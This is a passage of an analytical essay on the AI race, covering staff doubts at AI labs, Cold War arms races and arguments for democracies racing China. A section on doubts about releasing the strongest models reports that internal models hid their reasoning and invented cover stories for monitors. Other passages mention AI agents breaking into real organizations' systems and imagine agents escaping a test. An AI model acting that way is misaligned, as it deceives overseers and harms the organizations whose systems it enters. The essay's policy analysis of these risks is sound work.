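Carlsmith's decision to work at Anthropic does not depend heavily on the own-lab belief. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says this is "not a decisive crux", because a person can do good inside an organization that is harmful overall. He thinks some people he knows are right to work at organizations he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. Outsiders therefore cannot infer that a thoughtful person who works at a lab thinks the lab should exist. Carlsmith worried that people would infer this about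 him, and wrote the essay partly to prevent it. He also says he would be less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors.

He admits much that counts against the company. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and found that it depended on luck or on AI systems solving the problem. He had also heard complaints that Anthropic's staff were prone to groupthink and too confident that the company would put safety before profit, and he planned to judge this from inside.

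One reader thought the essay read "as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and accused Carlsmith of contorting his reasoning to take the job. Another replied that he had weighed the arguments differently. Because Carlsmith wrote the essay before joining, it contains no inside evidence about Anthropic. It is still useful because it records his doubts before he had colleagues, shares or a position to protect. If those doubts fade, readers can ask him what he learned. He also arranged to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there.

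Readers pressed Carlsmith about the shares. He agreed that they create a real conflict of interest, since a decision such as leaving the race could cost an employee a lot of money. He planned to accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and security. An Anthropic employee commenting on the essay thought that shares accounted for only a tiny part of the pressure on their own judgment, and named friends and colleagues, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know as stronger influences. Another commenter pointed out that people are not aware of everything that sways them.

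Giving the shares away does not fully remove the conflict. Another employee in the same discussion said that Anthropic matches its earlier staff's share donations three to one, up to half of their holdings. Someone who pledges $1 million in shares can thus direct $4 million to charity. An altruist might see a safety decision that halved the share price as taking $2 million from the causes they care about most.

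### What the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" want

An early version of the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signers, and the total later reached 1,386. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They think the world may need more time once AI can do AI research.

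Someone who was sure that their own lab's lead would keep AI safe would have little reason to want a brake on all frontier labs, including their own, so the signers evidently think that no single company's care is enough. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment, "No individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." But a signer can still think that their own lab is the safest and would make the best use of any extra time. The statement therefore counts against relying on one careful lab more than against the belief that one's own lab is safer than the others.

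The signers' jobs also matter to Zarkesh's argument. Of the twenty signers shown first, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines, a newer lab. They include OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. So senior people at the companies Anthropic is trying to stay ahead of say they share its main fear. None of the twenty works at xAI or a Chinese lab, so the list gives no reason to trust those developers more.

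Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, so an Anthropic employee needed no courage to join them. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign.

### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). These models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

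Anonymous employees can say things that would get them fired if they were named, but readers cannot check who they are or what they stand to gain. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report also groups the two companies together, so it gives little evidence about which is safer. It is more relevant to whether either company could handle the systems it hopes to build first, since building them first does not make AI safer if the company cannot control them.

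Staff at both companies were also discussing whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. He may have meant senior researchers, while the employees meant the people who run the business. Executives may also be as frightened as Marks says without their staff being able to tell. A leader who fears AI and believes that a worse company would otherwise win will give many of the same orders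 as one who cares only about profit.

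## Past races justified by fear of a worse rival

Several twentieth-century weapons programs began or grew because people feared that a worse rival would otherwise get ahead. Historians have since seen enough of the rivals' records to check those fears. In two American cases, the German atomic bomb and the missile gap, the rival was much further behind than people thought. In two others, the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons, the rival was working hard in secret. These four cases can show how people misjudge a rival and what they do when they find out, but they were picked for their variety, so they cannot show how often such fears are right.

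### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. They warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable at the time, because chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom only months earlier and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people believed that Germany might be up to two years ahead. After the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful for reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it, according to HistoryNet.

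According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial program. Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the American bomb, opened in 1943, so its scientists were racing a rival that had already given up on building one.

In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, the Alsos mission captured German papers in Strasbourg. The mission was a team that followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

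The project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined it to deter Hitler from using such a bomb, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that slow American progress had already made him doubt that the Germans could finish first. He says colleagues who shared his original motive most often stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, or worried about their careers. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so his example could not influence anyone else.

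Some of the project's leaders already saw the Soviet Union as a rival too. Rotblat recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Soon after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team removed a large stock of radium from a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to arrive.

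Defenders of the project can fairly say that Einstein and Szilard were right to want an American program in 1939, and that the war with Japan gave a separate reason to finish it. But a good reason to enter a race does not justify staying in it once the rival has gone, and hardly anyone at Los Alamos quit when Germany was no longer a threat. Altman was thinking of the project's scale and urgency when he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, but the project also shows how hard such an effort is to stop.

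### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the forecasts that the CIA and the armed services made in 1960. The table compares those forecasts with the figures that the agencies adopted in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

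| Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Even the joint estimate was probably too high, since later histories usually put the number of missiles at about four. American analysts concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, Soviet propaganda suggested a large force.

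The forecasts matched the interests of the people who made them. The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. When better evidence arrived, the Air Force cut its figure for 1961 by three-quarters, but the new figure was still twice the top of the joint range. Interest explains only part of the error, because even the lowest forecast was too high. The new evidence did, however, support the agencies' earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe.

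Satellite photographs did much to correct the mistake. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, examined them in January 1961 and saw none of the large launchers that Soviet ICBMs needed. By September, intelligence officials thought their current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high, according to a memo the State Department has since published.

President John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. His administration learned that the gap did not exist but still expanded the American missile force, which reached 1,054 ICBMs by 1967. Supporters of the expansion could argue that the Soviets also wanted a large force, and by about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the Americans. But fear of a gap may have helped create a real one, because some of the Soviet growth was probably a response to the American expansion.

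### The hydrogen bomb

American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. The historian Houghton writes that they expected it in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had forecast in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and they needed just over four. Many officials had forgotten this forecast or never heard it, and thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward.

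The test set off a secret debate about whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Its advocates argued that the Soviets were bound to succeed and might already be ahead. They said that giving up the weapon would make the United States a second-class power, or even amount to surrender.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), the government's scientific advisers on atomic energy under J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, though they gave it a better-than-even chance of succeeding within five years. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the bomb. They thought American work on it would not deter the Soviets, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built and used one. The other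 two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting all countries to pledge not to build it, and thought instruments would very probably detect preparations that led to a test. The committee also recommended a larger effort on atomic weapons.

President Harry Truman overruled the committee on January 31, 1950. The Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb, though Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States had no information about their program until they tested a bomb in August 1953. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, uses Russian archives to trace the program to June 1946, when Soviet theorists began studying the idea. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over details of American research. Soviet leaders took them as evidence of possible major advances, and in June they ordered their own weapons laboratory to investigate.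 But the main American design of the time did not work, and neither side had the lead that the other feared.

American restraint in 1950 would not have prevented this research, but it might have delayed the Soviet decision to build a bomb. Goncharov reports that Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the program, made no new administrative decisions about it between a conference in June 1949 and the day of Truman's announcement. In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov writes that a Soviet committee met within four days of the announcement and that the government ordered work on a one-megaton bomb on February 26. This timing suggests that Truman hurried the Soviets, but they had finished their first atomic bomb only the previous August and may have been ready to move on anyway. *Research note*, an article in *International Security*, reports that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus.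 It attributes the Soviet decisions partly to internal pressures.

York, a physicist who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if Truman had accepted the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did. Alarmed by their smaller test of 1953, the United States would have reached the same point between September 1955 and April 1956. York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958 without an American test to show them that a better design existed. The United States would meanwhile have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton bomb more powerful than the one the Soviets tested in 1953.

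*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) gives reasons to doubt the later date. Newer Soviet sources show that the 1953 bomb was a usable weapon, and suggest that it helped its designers reach the more powerful design of 1955. By August 1955 the designers also had an enlarged version of the 1953 bomb ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, so they might have had a megaton bomb that year even without the better design. This makes York's worst case more likely than he thought, but he had argued that restraint would have been safe even in that case.

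### Biological weapons

The United States began making biological weapons during the Second World War, partly because it feared that Germany and Japan would use them. Japan did, but Germany turned out to have almost no offensive program. The American program continued against the Soviet Union until November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research to defense. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and had little to gain from developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

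American officials knew little about the Soviet program and did not make the renunciation depend on it. In 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union then expanded its program under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organization, Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist there who later moved to the United States, wrote that his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. They too could justify their work by pointing to a rival they believed was cheating.

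In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the U.S. government to renounce biological weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In the early 1990s he led the investigation that disproved it. By then a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected and described the Soviet biological weapons program, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

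The United States did not resume its own offensive program. The fear of Soviet biological weapons had been justified, but nuclear deterrence still gave the Soviets a strong reason not to use biological weapons. The fact that nobody used them does not show how large the risk was.

### Why the judgments failed and when restraint was safe

Americans relied on reputation when they judged rival atomic bomb programs, expecting too much of Germany because of its famous physicists and too little of the Soviet Union because they thought it backward. A founder who relies on a rival's reputation for recklessness could make either mistake. The Sverdlovsk case also shows that supporters of restraint can trust a rival too much, just as supporters of a race can trust it too little.

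Discovering that a rival was weak was not enough to end a program. The Manhattan Project and the American missile force both acquired new purposes. The biological program did end, but the country could most easily do without that one. An AI lab would find it much harder to give up its frontier models.

Restraint was safest when a country could detect cheating or could do without the weapon. Nuclear tests left fallout, and launchers showed up in satellite photographs, but a country could hide biological weapons research inside a pharmaceutical plant. The United States could detect a Soviet nuclear test but not the years of research before it, so a pledge not to test hydrogen bombs would have been much easier to check than a pledge not to study them. For AI, this favors limits on things inspectors can measure, such as large training runs, over promises about a lab's intentions.

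### How AI differs

Governments ran or controlled all four programs, so Nixon could end one with an announcement. The leading AI developers are private companies, and none of their founders can stop a rival. However, a government could limit every AI company in its country at once, while no government in the Cold War could impose limits on the other side.

Oppenheimer's committee could also say that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen nonmilitary uses, so civilians would lose nothing if it were abandoned. AI already has more than a billion users, and a company can earn money from a new model as soon as it releases it. If a feared competitor turned out to be years behind, the company would still have commercial reasons to keep developing AI, and investors might even welcome the news.

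AI companies usually know more about their rivals' progress than the Manhattan Project knew about Germany's, because they can test one another's public models and hire one another's staff. A founder at a leading American company is therefore more likely to misjudge how careful an American rival is than how close behind it is. Estimates of China's position are less certain.

The largest difference between these races and AI is that the winner of an AI race may lose control of what it builds. Einstein and Szilard only had to believe that an atomic bomb would be less dangerous in American hands than in Hitler's, but an AI founder must also show that the company can control its system. Biological weapons come closest to posing this problem. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed the Soviet Union's own citizens, ten years after the United States had left that race.

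## The argument that democracies should build advanced AI before China

Some AI founders and politicians apply the own-lab belief to countries. They argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, that China will build it first if the United States holds back, and that the world will be safer if democracies build it first. This argument rests on the same four premises. A founder who distrusts another lab usually fears that it will lose control of its AI, whereas supporters of this argument often fear that an authoritarian government will use AI it does control to dominate other countries or make its rule at home permanent.

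A lab can make a careless rival less dangerous by sharing its safety methods, but sharing them with a dictator could increase the danger, because the dictator's AI would become more obedient.

The national argument is a reason to prefer an American developer to a Chinese one, but not to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI or the reverse. A founder who relies on it should be content for a domestic competitor to win.

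### The case made in 2024

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of weapons research into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks but had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

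Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI was improving very fast. He expected the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, since better sensors could find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

China was behind in 2024, but he thought it could catch up in two ways. It could outbuild the United States, since it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire American system has. It could also steal the key methods, or the finished models, from American labs with weak security. A dictator with superintelligence would no longer have to fear a coup, because robot soldiers and police would always obey.

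He also argued that a long lead would make AI development safer. Democracies that were two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check their systems, but a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because each side could win everything by breaking it and would fear that the other was about to do so.

Altman wrote on the same theme a month later in the *Washington Post*. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time". In a passage that OODA Loop (2024) quotes, he warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build new cyberweapons. These are all risks of misuse rather than accidents. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China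 in AI race* (2024) reports that he also wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition". He was now warning about a rival country, whereas nine years earlier he had told Musk it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first.

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote both phrases and point out that this language gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear an American project.

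### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei repeated the military argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to share advanced chips and chip-making machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join the coalition if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

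In September, Amodei called for AI development to slow down, but argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. He gave two reasons to fear this. Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and even if they avoided an accident, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

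The first reason applies the comparative safety premise to a country. The AI Safety Index supports this somewhat, since the Chinese companies it graded scored far below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though xAI scored no better than the Chinese companies. But American companies were not preventing alignment risks very carefully in 2026, when their agents broke into real organizations' systems. Amodei himself told every frontier company to act as if the worst of these incidents had happened to it.

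In November, Amodei still opposed letting authoritarian states build AI first, though he also wanted talks with China about safety. He had told CBS News that he held "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei vague about what a lead is. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories and wider use of AI. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure in ways the United States could neither detect nor repair. He also sees a contradiction in the September essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will remain an obedient weapon.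 A defender can answer that a sensible policy has to weigh both dangers because nobody knows which will occur.

### Weighing loss of control against misuse

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that racing to build advanced AI carries a 20% risk that people lose control of it, whoever leads. If people keep control, the chance of grave misuse, such as conquest or a permanent dictatorship, is 5% if democracies win and 40% if their rival does. Democracies have a 70% chance of winning.

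If people keep control, the chance of misuse is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%. People keep control in 80% of cases, so misuse adds 12.4 percentage points to the 20% risk of losing control, for a total of about 32%.

Now suppose both sides agree to slow down and the risk of losing control falls to 8%. Democracies lose their advantage under the agreement, so each side is equally likely to end up in the lead, and the chance of misuse rises to 22.5%. The total risk is 8% + 92% × 22.5%, or about 29%.

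| Course | Loss of control | Misuse, if people keep control | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 15.5% | 32% |
| Coordinated slowdown | 8% | 22.5% | 29% |
| Race, if control is easier than expected | 10% | 15.5% | 24% |

Slowing down is better if racing carries a 20% risk of losing control. Racing is better if that risk is 10%, and the two options are equal at about 15.6%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the Chinese government and still disagree about racing, because one of them thinks AI is harder to control. The average level of danger affects this decision because slowing down reduces one danger and increases the other, whereas it cancels out of the break-even condition when a single lab decides whether to enter a race.

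If control is easier, a slowdown would be safer too, but in this example its total risk would still be higher than the race's. If the slowdown's risk of losing control fell in proportion, from 8% to 4%, its total risk would be about 26%, compared with 24% for the race.

Amodei's plan to slow down within the American lead is a middle course between the full race and the agreement. Suppose it cuts the risk of losing control from 20% to 14%. If democracies still have a 70% chance of winning, the total risk is about 27%, which is better than both alternatives. But if they use up their whole lead and their chance of winning falls to 50%, the total risk is about 33%, which is worse than both. The plan works only if democracies can reduce the risk of losing control substantially while giving up a small part of their lead.

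The table also treats losing control and grave misuse as equally bad. Many people would disagree, since a dictatorship might end someday and extinction would not. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it was better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a small chance that an atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. Someone who thinks losing control is four times as bad as grave misuse should prefer the slowdown even in the table's last case.

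### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two main assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenseless, it would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger:

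- China doesn't realize what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no need to.
- The United States keeps its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centers.
- China thinks it will probably win, but then the race is close and the United States has no spare lead to use on safety.

Spying creates a further problem. If China can steal the results, the American lead disappears. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

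The table above leaves out the risk of war. In its last case, racing is almost five percentage points safer than the slowdown. An additional chance of about 6% that the race causes a catastrophic war would erase that advantage.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that a country would start such a war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also describe ways war could start less deliberately. Governments in a hurry might let AI help make decisions about nuclear weapons. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also increase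 tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The military assumption also affects the risk of losing control. A country gets a decisive advantage only if its AI improves too fast for others to match, and Katzke and Futerman argue that control is hardest in those conditions. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends racing with the last row of the table, which assumes both that control is easy and that a rival could do terrible harm by winning. If progress is slow enough for the 10% to be right, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage, so the 40% is probably too high.

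They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9.

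That low threshold comes from the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose, in which joint restraint is worth five times as much as winning alone. Aschenbrenner would put the value of winning much higher. They also admit that a frightened government could reasonably build superintelligence. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction would build it.

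### Whether China is racing

The best American models seem to be months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though the exact gap is hard to measure because American labs keep their strongest models private. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks the world needs a slowdown of many years, and says the American lead is nowhere near that long.

A shortage of chips holds Chinese companies back. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In 2025, a Tencent executive called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Bauschard cites estimates that American data centers outnumber Chinese ones by more than ten to one, though sources define a data center differently.

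China's intentions are less clear. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a similar argument, that many people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investment or looser rules, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

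American politicians and executives have used the race with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 where senators from both parties said America had to beat China and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". People who profit from a threat can exaggerate it, as happened with the missile gap, but their interest does not show that the threat is imaginary.

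Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that remarks by Xi Jinping to the Politburo in April 2025 showed that the Communist Party "knows where it is behind" and was mobilizing vast resources to catch up with and surpass the United States. Feith (2026) told another Senate committee that the Trump administration was right to think America must win. Xi's remarks are good evidence that China wants to lead in AI as an industry and a source of national power, but weaker evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence. A country could try to lead in robots, factories and ordinary AI products without joining that race.

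China reacted badly to Amodei's proposal in September. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, an article with the same title as the lab employees' statement, reports that Beijing described the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Guo's remarks are supportive of global governance in general, but they don't show what limits China would accept on its own AI.

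Amodei presented his plan partly as a way to slow down without losing the American lead. A Chinese official reading it would have seen both an offer to reduce a shared danger and a promise that China would stay behind. Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

Talk of a race could start one, even if there was none at first. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

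### Inspection, cheating and chips

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty was that either side could break it. How much this matters depends on how likely cheating is to succeed. Suppose that in the invented example China cheats undetected. The risk of losing control goes back up to 20% and the democracies' chance of leading falls to 20%, which brings the total risk to about 46%, much worse than in an open race. The agreement is still better than racing, on average, if the chance of such cheating is below about 21%, so inspectors have to be good but not perfect.

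Arms treaties are rare partly because a country may refuse to prove that it has no forbidden weapons if the proof also reveals the weapons it does have. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be smaller for superintelligence than for AI in general. An army, a hospital and a bank may all use similar AI systems, so nobody could easily inspect them all. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and governments could keep these separate from the computers that run their military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into the chips could provide further checks.

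They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better methods to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspection may therefore work for some years and then fail, so an agreement should use those years to make AI safer.

Groups that want the option to slow down are trying to make inspection easier. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that technical tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. IFP's report responding to the lab employees' July letter recommends that the American government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare ways to verify them.

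So far the two governments have agreed on something much smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to establish it in September 2026, around the time of Xi's state visit, and Amodei welcomed the move. The hotline would not restrict either country's AI, but it could prevent a misunderstanding. For example, if an American lab's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, as agents have already broken into other companies' systems, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack.

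Export controls can also lower the risk, because they slow the rival without making anyone else go faster. If tighter controls raised the democracies' chance of winning from 70% to 85% in the first example, the total risk of racing would fall from 32% to 28%, about the same as with an agreement. Anthropic says democracies could have a commanding lead in 2028 if the United States tightens its controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models, and that China could be close to the frontier if it doesn't. Anthropic competes with those labs, but the complaints from Chinese executives support its claim that controls work.

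Critics think the chip controls help create the rivalry they are meant to manage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. The controls also make an agreement harder to reach, since China would have to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to keep it behind. Amodei wants both to keep the controls and to cooperate on safety. This may be possible, and the United States could even trade the controls for inspections, but only if it were willing to relax them.

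### Whether to seek an agreement first

Lifland and his colleagues would change the order of Amodei's plan. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, they think the United States should resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while looking for ways to slow China down.

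Both sides would race in some circumstances, and both want to slow China if they have to. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei has said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a country with a lead of months could gain part of that time on its own. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping with the safety research. No plausible American lead is that long, so in his view the United States needs an agreement with China even if China is as dangerous as Amodei believes.

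The weakness of Lifland's plan is its first step, because if the United States paused and China did not respond, the United States would lose part of its lead and some of its bargaining power. How much it lost would depend on how long the government waited before resuming. A fixed three-month pause would risk much less than an open-ended one, but China would know exactly how long it had to wait.

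### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), co-written by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, rejects both a voluntary moratorium and an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It rejects the moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would have no force. It rejects the American project because China could see such a project from space and would respond before the United States finished.

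Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any country that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly spoil a model's training, then openly attack data centers or their power supply with computer viruses, and as a last resort use missiles. They have reason to stop a project whether they expect it to succeed or to run out of control. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, since data centers are easy to damage and very slow and expensive to bury underground.

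*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests ways to keep deterrence between AI rivals stable. Governments should state in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, and build large data centers far from cities. To protect a site's secrets, they could also use AI inspectors that report only whether the site is following the rules.

Sabotage might slow a race considerably without a treaty, but it might also start a war. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a large project, and if they couldn't, the next step would be to bomb a nuclear power. Deterrence also requires each side to know which projects are dangerous. A government could attack an ordinary data center that it mistook for a superintelligence project, or fail to deter a project it didn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will push countries to accept inspections.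 Their plan therefore needs much of the same inspection as a treaty, and the two could support each other.

### Who "democracies" would be

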